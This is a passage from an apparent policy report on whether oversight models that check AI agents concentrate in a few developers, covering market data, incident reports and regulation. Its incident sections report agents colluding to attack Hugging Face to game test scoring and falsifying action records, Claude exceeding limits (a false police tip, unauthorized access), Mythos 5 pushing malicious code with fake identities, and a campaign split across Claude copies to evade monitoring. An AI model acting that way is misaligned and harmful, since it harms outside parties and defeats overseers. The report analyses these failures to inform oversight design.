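The gaps are longer on other tests. Epoch AI, a research group, measures general ability with its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking and security tasks, and *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 benchmarks.

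| Test | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| Raschka, on December 3, 2026 | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Ergo) |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| The same study, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

In the last two rows, open-weight models do relatively worse on private questions, which outsiders can't see, perhaps because developers tune the models to the public ones. An attacker's methods are more like the private questions, so public scores may overstate how well an open-weight model would work as an overseer.

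Still, a lack of general ability is probably not what keeps open-weight models from being used as overseers. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had been Anthropic's strongest public model two months earlier, and Anthropic's default overseer for Claude Code is only a mid-range model. Running the model would be a bigger obstacle for a hospital. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best model that can run on a single server scores ten points below the top score on one index, and the best that can run on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below.

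Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, also surveyed developers with the research firm SlashData. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaint was infrastructure cost, cited by 27 percent of those surveyed, while 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. In September, the best open-weight model cost 60 percent as much as the closed leader and scored three points lower. But low prices are not guaranteed. DeepSeek at least doubled its output price in August.

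### Counting overseers

Many companies say they sell oversight. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026) lists 46 suppliers and products for AI governance and compares 23 of them. Frontier, which sells research to the executives who buy such products, based its directory on what suppliers publish about themselves. It says the directory is not a ranking or a study of market shares.

The figure of 46 overstates the number of overseers as defined here. Frontier distinguishes several jobs that suppliers call governance, including running a company's AI programme, testing models, authorizing decisions and detecting attacks. Some products keep a register of every AI system in a company but can block actions by only a few of them. The market also seems to be consolidating, since the directory lists some specialists together with larger companies, such as Lakera with Check Point and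 CalypsoAI with F5.

A count of sellers doesn't show how many models the overseers run on. Suppose 40 companies with equal market shares sell overseers. The concentration index for sellers, which is the sum of their squared percentage shares, is 250. If 24 of them rent their models from Anthropic, 12 rent from OpenAI and 4 use the same open-weight model, the index for model developers is 4,600 (60² + 30² + 10²).

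No public dataset appears to record which model each overseer runs on, and the gap is hard to fill from existing data. Ramp records who receives a payment, but not what the model does. Payment data also omit any overseer that a developer includes at no charge, such as Claude Code's, which is among the most widely available. OpenRouter classifies accounts by signals such as how often they call tools and how many turns they take. An overseer that reads one action and returns one verdict calls no tools and takes one turn, so OpenRouter could mistake it for a person.

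Open guard models are an alternative to renting, but large developers supply many of them. Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3Guard in September, and OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October. Each company built its guard from its own general models. All three guards are more than a year old and mainly classify text, such as chat messages, rather than agents' actions. *StepGuard* and *BraveGuard*, described earlier, are newer and made for agents, but BraveGuard started from an existing guard. A university can improve such a model for a specific task, though the improved model may inherit mistakes from the company that trained the original.

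### What favours the companies that sell agents

When a developer includes an overseer with its agent, as Anthropic does on most plans, a rival's overseer adds less. Suppose the built-in overseer and the rival each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. Together they miss 4.6 percent. Without a built-in overseer, the rival would stop 90 of every 100 harmful actions. With one, it would stop only 5.4 more, although it is just as good and costs just as much to run. Some hospitals will still pay for that improvement, but fewer than would pay if the agent came without an overseer.

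Large platforms also encounter more failures. Suppose one action in 100,000 causes a serious incident, and a developer wants 1,000 real examples to train an overseer. The hospital group, with 12,000 actions an hour, would need almost a year of continuous operation to produce them. A platform with 1,000 customers of that size would have them in about eight hours. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, described earlier, shows that records exist at this scale. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could also gain an advantage by training directly on users' feedback.

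Artificial examples reduce this advantage, and researchers have trained useful guards on them. A company that oversees agents from several developers can also collect failures that no single developer sees. But it needs customers to get any records, and Anthropic and OpenAI already have both.

### Signals that outsiders lack

Developers can also see inside their own models. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, examines five sources of information for oversight. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-profit groups and universities. The table lists the five sources and adds who can usually get each one when the agent runs on a closed model.

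| Source | Who has it | How it could weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Anyone who can see the agent's actions | Models recognize tests and behave differently in them |
| Written reasoning | Often only the developer | It may become less readable or less revealing |
| Activations and circuits | Only the developer | Methods for reading them are still immature |
| Memory | The developer, and the platform if it stores the memory as text | Models may store memories in forms people can't read |
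| Honesty training | Only the developer can do it | Honesty learned in training may not carry over to real use |

The study's main finding is that these foundations will probably erode unless developers act, and it identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. Written reasoning is the most informative source today, but it is under significant pressure. Watching actions provides a minimum level of oversight where harmful actions are obvious, but it isn't enough by itself. Some commercial systems already use simple readings of activations, but the more advanced methods are not ready to replace what may be lost.

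These are judgments rather than measurements. In the study, "likely" means an estimated 55 to 75 percent chance that a pathway reaches the stated severity before AI research is fully automated. Some of the experts work for the developers whose methods they were assessing. The experts also disagreed about whether future models will reason in a form people can't read. In a personal note on the study, Taylor calls current oversight decent because people can usually catch an AI that deliberately does something bad.

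If written reasoning stops being informative, developers lose the advantage of being the only ones who see it, and every overseer has to rely on agents' actions. If developers then learn to read activations reliably, their advantage becomes larger than before, because a model's internal state is harder to share with customers than a summary of its reasoning. The advantage may be modest today, since the experiments described earlier gave conflicting results on how much an overseer gains from seeing an agent's reasoning.

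The study recommends that developers keep the most informative signals out of training, so that a model doesn't learn to make those signals look good. Only developers can do this, and an outside overseer can't tell from an agent's actions whether they have. Taylor also wants researchers to find out which kinds of monitoring fail together, which would help a hospital choose a second overseer that catches problems the first misses.

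Whoever hosts an open-weight agent can record its full reasoning and activations and share them with any overseer. A hospital that ran its agents on Kimi K3.1 Pro could give an independent company everything that Moonshot, the model's developer, could see. That company would still need the expertise to interpret activations, and might have to start again whenever the hospital changed models.

### What favours other suppliers

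Many businesses already buy from more than one developer. In Ramp's October data, 56.8 percent of businesses paid for some AI product, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic, and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both, about half of those that paid for AI. When the share was 16 percent, Kharazian suggested in *Anthropic's breakout month* that different teams might prefer different tools, or that firms might be trying both before settling on one. Firms have not settled so far, and Kharazian writes in *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* that changing models costs little.

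Each built-in overseer checks only its own company's agent, so a hospital that buys agents from two companies doesn't automatically get independent oversight of either. The hospital does have a reason to want one system that oversees both, and Frontier advises buyers to look for controls that work across all their AI systems.

A hospital may prefer to run an overseer on its own machines so that no outside company receives patient records. But 26 percent of the developers in Mozilla's survey named security, privacy or compliance as a difficulty with open models. Closed suppliers often include certified security and contract terms for health data, so a cautious hospital could choose either option.

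The need for speed favours small models, and Interconnects expects open models to win more of the market for repetitive automated tasks. Checking thousands of routine actions is one such task. However, frontier developers also supply small and mid-range models for this work, as the products described earlier show.

Price matters more when the overseer reads more. Tokens used by agents on OpenRouter cost an average of $0.12 per million in the week of November 9. At that price, an overseer that read 5,000 tokens for each of the hospital's 12,000 actions an hour would cost $7.20 an hour. A model ten times as expensive would cost $72. Both are trivial next to the wages of a hundred reviewers, so the hospital might as well buy the better model. But agents' requests averaged 86,200 tokens in October, and reading that much for every action would cost about $1.1 million a year at the lower price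 and $10.9 million at the higher one. Cheap overseers, or tiers with a cheap model at the bottom, are therefore most attractive to hospitals that want every action judged in its full context.

Some buyers will also pay for an overseer because its seller has no stake in the agent. No market data show how many buyers do this, or how many of them end up with a product that can run on models from the agent's own developer, as Watcher can.

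## Incident reports of missing, late or shared failures of oversight

Product tests measure how well an overseer judges the actions it is given. In the serious incidents that AI developers and testers disclosed in 2026, usually no overseer was checking the agents at the time, or someone read the records only weeks later. A more accurate overseer model would have changed little. It mattered more who could run agents without oversight and whether anyone else was watching.

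### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, conducted the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

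OpenAI already had suitable overseers, but neither its internal monitor nor Auto-review covered these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the monitors "did not run" on them, while William Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), writes that OpenAI intentionally disabled monitoring. On either account, one operator's decision left every agent in the tests without oversight. Using overseers from three different developers would not have helped if the operator could leave out all of them.

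A hospital could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If one overseer covers all 1,000 of its agents, and IT staff pause it for a weekend of software testing, every agent goes without oversight. If each department runs its own overseer, pausing the one for a department with 250 agents leaves the other 750 covered, even if every overseer uses the same model.

OpenAI's models were probably good enough to catch the attack. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitor for the investigation. Still, the incident is a stronger argument for wider monitoring coverage than for monitors from a different model family.

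People missed warnings too. An internal OpenAI team had noticed the message board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to an outage in early July did not know the significance of either. Their repairs happened to erase the board, and the agents had rebuilt it by July 8. Hugging Face, which was watching its own systems, cut off the agents' access on July 13 and disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19, six days after Hugging Face cut off access, and its staff connected the alert to the intrusion a day later.

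OpenAI now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The requirement closes the gap, but OpenAI still decides whether to follow it.

### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. For example, Claude had submitted sensitive forms and accessed data that was supposed to require a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

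One of those forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the agent told a police site it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic found the tip in its logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on October 7. The police called the delay "unacceptable."

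Anthropic was responsible for watching this agent, whose instructions had a gap. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that they barred the agent from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. An overseer trained by any company might have allowed the tip if it applied those instructions literally. A spam filter stopped the tip from reaching investigators, but it also kept the police from noticing the tip.

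Anthropic had also been slow to find four earlier cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to outside systems during hacking tests. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three. Staff found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, when they were collecting records for an outside review by METR and discovered a set of transcripts the search had missed.

All four cases occurred in tests built by the same outside partner. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The setup was a common point of failure, and an overseer that relied on the same description of it could have made the same mistake as the agents.

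Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new overseer for such tests. If an agent tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the overseer blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This fits the four hacking tests well, but it might not have stopped the police tip, because that agent was supposed to use real websites.

### One model in nine runs

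The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July 2026, with internet access on and the model developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that another user of the site had flagged the code as malicious.

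AISI had no real-time monitoring specific to the test. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour. AISI says a dedicated overseer could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
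| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. If the runs had been independent, a difference as large as the one between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time, but that figure does not apply here. For the same reason, the nine runs are weaker evidence that copies of a model behave alike than nine separate incidents would be.

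In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A second copy, asked directly about the attack in a separate conversation, might therefore have objected to it, but an overseer that read the first copy's reasoning might have accepted its claim that the targets weren't real.

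The problems were most prominent in Mythos 5, but Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other providers. So an overseer from another company could accept the same bad excuse, although the study tested models as agents, not as overseers.

### Anderson's case for other model families

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues from these incidents that an overseer should always be a different model from the agent, and ideally from a different family. Anderson is more concerned with misbehaviour that a particular situation brings out, such as an impossible task and a message board full of other agents cheating, than with a model that secretly pursues the same goal everywhere, which many accounts of dangerous AI assume. Copies of one model may react to such a situation in the same way, so a large group could start misbehaving at once. If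 the overseer is another copy, it might misbehave too.

Anderson writes that this could happen if agents pass ideas to one another or all read the same thing, such as a popular website or a company's shared code. Suppose a note in the hospital's scheduling system leads one model to treat every cancellation as authorized. All 250 scheduling agents might act on the note, and an overseer running the same model might approve their actions. An overseer running a model from another family might read the note differently. One running the same model could avoid the error if, like Claude Code's classifier, it never saw the note.

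The Hugging Face attack offers some support. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90 percent quickly joined it. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO."

Anderson admits that it is unclear how strong this influence was. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that joined may have been easy to persuade. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were at most 6 percent of them. Anderson also calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative, because the public did not know how much safety training the models had received. He cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that it is currently easy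 to limit how bad behaviour spreads between agents. It is unclear whether such behaviour can spread to overseers.

On the day Anderson's essay was published, OpenAI reported that some agents had refused to take part and that some had even taken destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Anderson had seen no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the group. Copies of a model can evidently disagree in the same situation, which is a further reason for caution.

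The larger uncertainty is whether models from a different family would behave differently. Anderson notes that the possible explanations imply different amounts of correlation between models. An overseer from another company should help if the cause is a quirk of one company's training, but it may have the same weakness if the cause is rewarding models for high scores, which many developers do. On exam questions and similar tests, errors are only slightly less correlated between families than within them. The attack doesn't show how another family would have behaved, because both models that OpenAI names as taking part were its own.

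Anderson also warns against expecting too much from an additional overseer, because as long as training rewards the bad behaviour, it encourages models to learn subtler versions of it. One of his examples supports centralization. In 2025, a hacking group known as GTG-1002 divided a spying campaign among copies of Claude so that each task looked harmless, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognize the tasks as parts of one campaign. An overseer from another model family would also have needed to see all the tasks together, which Anthropic was best placed to do.

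### How the incidents came to light

No AI overseer watching the agents live was the first to reveal any of these incidents.

| Incident | Delay before the organization running the agent noticed | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | About seven months | Collecting records for METR |
| False police tip | 72 days | Anthropic's test logs |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 8 days | A security alert inside OpenAI |
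| AISI's hacking challenge | 3 days | A security alert about outgoing data |

This pattern may partly reflect which incidents become public. An overseer that stops a dangerous command usually leaves only a line in a log, and harmful actions that nobody notices are never reported. The public cases are those where oversight failed but someone eventually found out. There are only a few, and most happened during tests with safeguards deliberately reduced. They show that certain failures are possible, but not what share of harmful actions overseers miss or how common such failures are in hospitals.

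Most of the facts also come from the organizations responsible. METR's investigation is the main exception, and even it depended heavily on OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove non-public information, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important without the report saying so. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it made some drafting decisions partly out of concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, though it stands by its conclusions. The investigation did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the claim that monitoring would have caught the attack a day earlier rests on OpenAI's word.

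The investigators could not read the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the incident. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their actions. The model missed several other instances, and METR thinks it missed them mostly because the cases were complex. A second analysis with another company's model could have tested that explanation. OpenAI supplied both the records and the model that read them, so the outside review was more centralized than it appeared.

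The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to determine which training runs produced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes address the cause. These investigations could take weeks or months.

### A protective tool that failed everywhere

Shared protection has failed on a much larger scale outside AI. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon software, which protects computers against attacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures.

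The 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of those running Windows. They caused so much disruption because many belonged to large organizations that other people depend on. A supplier of overseers could likewise oversee a small share of all agents and still be a dangerous point of failure if its customers included most of a country's hospitals.

According to CrowdStrike's own review, a program that should have rejected the faulty file had a bug. The company then sent the file to all its customers at once. Some had chosen to stay on older versions of the software, but that setting did not cover this type of file. CrowdStrike later promised to release such updates in stages. If it had started with 1 percent of the affected machines and stopped when they crashed, only about 85,000 machines would have been affected.

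An overseer that runs on its developer's servers can also change for every customer at once, and a bad change might be much harder to notice than a crash. Suppose an update raises the miss rate of the hospital's small overseer from 10 to 20 percent. At 12 harmful actions an hour, about 1.2 more would get past it each hour, while everything appeared to work normally. The hospital could test each new version on harmful actions it had prepared itself, but it would need about 200 per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase.

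A second supplier also protects against a bad update, because two companies are unlikely to release one on the same day. This protection doesn't depend on their models making different mistakes, so it would remain even if the correlations measured between model families apply fully to overseers.

### When an overseer becomes unavailable

No public incident report appears to describe an outage at a model provider that stopped the overseers depending on it. The nearest published case of withdrawn access involved models that an agent used to write code. In June 2025, the press had reported that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, when Windsurf's chief executive announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for several Claude models with less than five days' notice. A company that rents an overseer from a competitor could lose it in the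 same way.

The response to an incident can also make a model unavailable. AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models when it found the malicious code, and OpenAI locked away the internal model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. Any overseer built on one of those models would have stopped working when investigators needed it. A hospital that might have to shut down the model its agents run on in an emergency therefore has a practical reason to run its overseer on a different model.

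A hospital also has to decide what its agents may do during an outage. If the hospital group lets them continue unchecked for two hours, 24 harmful actions go through, compared with about 3 under its normal two-tier system. Blocking every action that needs review is safer but also delays patients' drug orders. People could take over the reviews, but if they refused only 13.6 percent of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, about 21 would go through. If a backup overseer from another company missed 15 percent, about 4 would go through.

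## Laws, standards and policy proposals under each outcome

Most AI safety rules apply to companies that build frontier models or to people who supervise AI systems. Hardly any apply to models that supervise other models, so current law would give little guidance to a hospital whose AI overseer was unavailable for two hours. Governments have yet to decide most of the rules for such models, and the right rules depend on whether oversight concentrates in a few models or spreads across many.

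### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to regulating oversight directly. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand them, override their output and stop them. In June 2026 the EU postponed this duty to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A pharmacy agent that counts as part of a medical device could fall under the later date, while an agent that only schedules appointments might not count as high-risk.

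Under the Act, the provider must build in oversight measures or tell the hospital which ones to use. The hospital must assign competent people with the authority to act, but *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Act doesn't clearly oblige the hospital to carry out the measures the provider specified. A separate code of practice for general-purpose models, which 24 developers have signed, names loss of control as a risk but offers almost no guidance on how to control agents.

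An AI overseer would probably count as an AI system under the EU AI Act's broad definition, but that alone doesn't make it high-risk, and Article 14 concerns oversight by natural persons. A hospital could use a model to help its staff watch 1,000 agents, and Article 14 sets no standard for how good or independent that model has to be.

Assigning a person to oversee an agent doesn't guarantee oversight either. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene usefully only if they understand what the system can do, see what it is doing and have real control over it. The agent products they observed offer buttons to pause or approve an agent's work, but much less help with understanding it. In one example they cite, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces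 of US presidents lie farthest apart. Anyone checking the answer would have to read as much text as in a research paper. An employee who misses a mistake in such a record may be blamed for a failure that the product's design made hard to catch, a position that Passi and Singh call a "moral crumple zone."

These conditions for human overseers also suit AI overseers. An outside model that can block an agent's actions but can't see the agent's records can do little more than pause the agent.

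Three US states, New York, California and Illinois, regulate the largest AI developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the reporting duties in New York and California, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law, the first state law to require independent audits.

| Rule | Who has to act | Main requirement | When |
|---|---|---|---|
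| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can oversee | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
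| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Undergo an independent audit every year | Audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed it | Hire outside auditors | By December 31, 2026 |

*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories of the voluntary accord as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the current terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

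In February 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative to develop voluntary standards for how agents from different companies work together, stay secure and identify themselves. It focuses mainly on agents rather than the models that check them.

None of these rules appears to require the model checking an agent to come from a different developer, or even to be a different model. The Illinois law and the accord call for outside auditors, but those auditors examine a company. A yearly audit might reveal that a developer had never tested its overseer on drug orders, but it could not provide a second opinion on any of the hospital group's 12,000 actions an hour. If the hospital's overseer misses a leak of patient records, the state laws on frontier AI don't require the hospital to report the overseer's mistake, though health privacy law may require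 it to report the leak.

### If oversight concentrates

Financial regulators have already faced a similar problem with cloud companies. When thousands of banks rely on the same few, a regulator that supervises each bank separately can overlook the risk that one company's failure will disrupt them all. The EU and Britain now supervise such suppliers directly, and governments could do the same with major providers of AI oversight.

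Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers. Supervisors use the registers to decide which suppliers are critical, based on how many important firms depend on a supplier, how badly its failure would disrupt them and how easily they could replace it. In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A lead supervisor can demand information from these companies, inspect their premises and recommend changes. If a company refuses to cooperate, the supervisor can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months.

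Britain's regime for critical third parties is similar, except that the Treasury decides which suppliers it covers. Those suppliers must report serious incidents and test whether they could keep working through a severe disruption. In both systems, each bank remains responsible for its choice of supplier.

The registers may be the most useful part to copy, because they could fill the gap in public data about overseers' models. If hospitals had to report the model, developer and platform behind every overseer, a regulator would learn whether 40 sellers were all reselling the same two models. The regulator would have to keep the register confidential, because attackers could use it to choose which models to study.

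Reid and colleagues explain in their August 2026 report for the Australian government that hospitals can't easily collect this information themselves. An organization that uses one model for many jobs has chosen to and can change its mind. But when agents from several organizations interact, they are likely to depend on the same few commercial models by accident, and no organization can see this unless an agreement requires the others to disclose it. On the open internet, nobody can verify it.

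Regulators would also have to examine fallback plans together. Suppose one company oversees agents for 60 percent of hospitals, another does so for 30 percent, and every customer of the larger company names the smaller one as its backup. If the larger company's service fails, the smaller one will have three times its normal work and may fail too. Each hospital's plan looks adequate alone, so the problem appears only when someone compares the plans or runs an exercise with all the hospitals at once.

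Critical-supplier rules are meant to control concentration, but they could increase it, because a large developer can absorb the fixed cost of inspections more easily than a small one and hospitals may treat official designation as a mark of quality. The rules could also be too slow. Supervisors published DORA's first list of critical suppliers nearly three years after the law entered into force, whereas Anthropic replaced the default overseer in Claude Code within eight months.

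### Easier to inspect, easier to capture

Having only a few overseers would simplify a regulator's work. A regulator with thirty inspectors could assign ten to each of three companies, but if there were 300 companies, each inspector would have to check ten. An injured patient could also identify a defendant more easily, and that defendant would probably be rich enough to pay. When inspectors found a fault, one repair would protect every hospital using that overseer.

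Regulators who deal with only a few companies may also come to depend on them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the US government reviewed its framework for testing models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, then kept it from the public. Critics feared this would give some developers a head start. In Europe, according to *Regulating AI Agents*, critics complained that several leading US developers had privileged access as the code of practice neared completion, which gave them too much influence over the final text.

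Developers also propose laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan that OpenAI published in June. Under the plan, Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then stop states from making their own rules. One national standard would be easier to follow, but states would lose the power to correct its mistakes. Rule-writing would therefore be more concentrated, even if many companies supplied overseers. The companies know their models better than regulators do, so their involvement doesn't prove that any of these rules is bad, but it is a reason to publish the rules and let outsiders criticize them.

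A shared overseer would also give unusual power to whoever controls it. Suppose a government wants hospitals to stop prescribing a lawful but controversial drug. Today it would need thousands of pharmacists to cooperate, and some would refuse or talk to journalists. If one overseer approved every drug order in the country, officials could press a single company to add a rule blocking the drug. Pharmacists might mistake the blocked orders for ordinary false alarms.

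A company could abuse the same position for profit. If the overseer's developer also sold billing agents, it could have the overseer treat every transfer of data to a competitor's agent as a possible leak. The overseer could also disadvantage competitors by accident, because one trained mostly on its own company's tools may block unfamiliar ones more often.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that a central safety system could be captured. The warning applies even to a developer that everyone trusts today, because owners change, and the more a central overseer controls, the more governments and criminals will want to take it over.

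A government can abuse even a system with many overseers by ordering all of them to block the drug. But it would probably have to do so through a public rule that hospitals and patients could challenge in court. Similar publicity could make a central overseer harder to abuse, so lawmakers could require its owner to publish the overseer's general rules, as OpenAI already does with its default policy, and to keep a permanent record of every change. They could also require officials to get a court order before demanding a change, and forbid the owner from using oversight records to compete with its customers.

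These safeguards would slow the owner down, and attackers would read the published rules too. A company that discovers a new attack can't wait for a notice period to end. It would need an emergency exception, which someone abusing the overseer would also use. A law could let the company act at once but require it to justify the change to an outside body within a few days.

### If oversight spreads

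The main objection to having many overseers is that the weakest one sets the level of safety. Suppose ten hospitals share patient records, and an attacker who gets past one hospital's overseer can reach every hospital's records. Nine of the overseers miss 3 percent of attacks and the tenth misses 30 percent. An attacker who chooses a hospital at random succeeds 5.7 percent of the time, but one who knows which overseer is weakest succeeds 30 percent of the time. The objection is weaker for harm that stays inside one hospital, such as a wrong drug order, because the average quality of the overseers then matters more.

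Some firms may also prefer a weak overseer. Reid and colleagues give the example of sales agents that learn to keep prices high without being told to. The firms that run these agents profit at their customers' expense, so they have no reason to buy an overseer that would detect this behavior. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that marketplace rules make monitoring compulsory for every participant.

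Regulators could require each overseer to pass a minimum competence test. Reid and colleagues describe a method for human reviewers that would also work for models. A tester slips known mistakes into the normal stream of cases and counts how many the reviewer catches. Suppose a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that an overseer misses fewer than 10 percent of harmful actions. If the test contains 200 such actions, the overseer may miss at most 12. An overseer with a true miss rate of 5 percent would still fail about one time in five. The regulator could use a larger test or allow retakes, although retakes also give bad overseers more chances to pass by luck. It would also need to limit false alarms, because otherwise an overseer could pass by blocking every action.

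According to *Regulating AI Agents*, technical standards under the EU's AI Act describe how to measure accuracy but leave providers to decide how much accuracy is enough. The EU therefore doesn't yet have a pass mark that others could copy.

A test can also be too easy if it examines only final answers. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, researchers asked an agent to average the speeds of a group of fruit flies. The agent used a single fly to represent the group. Its answer passed the automatic check because it happened to fall within the permitted range, and the researchers found the error only when they reviewed the agent's steps. An overseer might likewise block a dangerous drug order because the order is unusually long, not because the dose is wrong. A tester could catch this by using pairs of orders that differ only in dose.

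Small suppliers would be least able to afford testing, so a strict test could push oversight back towards the large developers. A public body could reduce this effect by running the test for free.

### Shared identity, shared records and responsibility

Overseers at different firms also need to know whose agents they are dealing with. Without reliable identities, an agent with a bad record can return under a new name, and one owner can have many agents vouch for one another. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents.

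The technical standards for agent identity already exist, but no widely trusted organization issues the credentials. A company has little incentive to issue them to agents it doesn't control. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one Let's Encrypt filled on the web by giving websites free, automatic security certificates. They suggest a government-funded standards body may be best placed to do the same for agents, but report that none has taken this on. They also expect such shared infrastructure to cost much less if it is built before agents are widespread.

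An organization that issued identities to every agent would itself be a central point of control. It could cut off a hospital's agents by revoking their credentials, as effectively as a shared overseer could by blocking them. Decentralized oversight may therefore depend on a centralized registry, which would need many of the same legal limits as a shared overseer.

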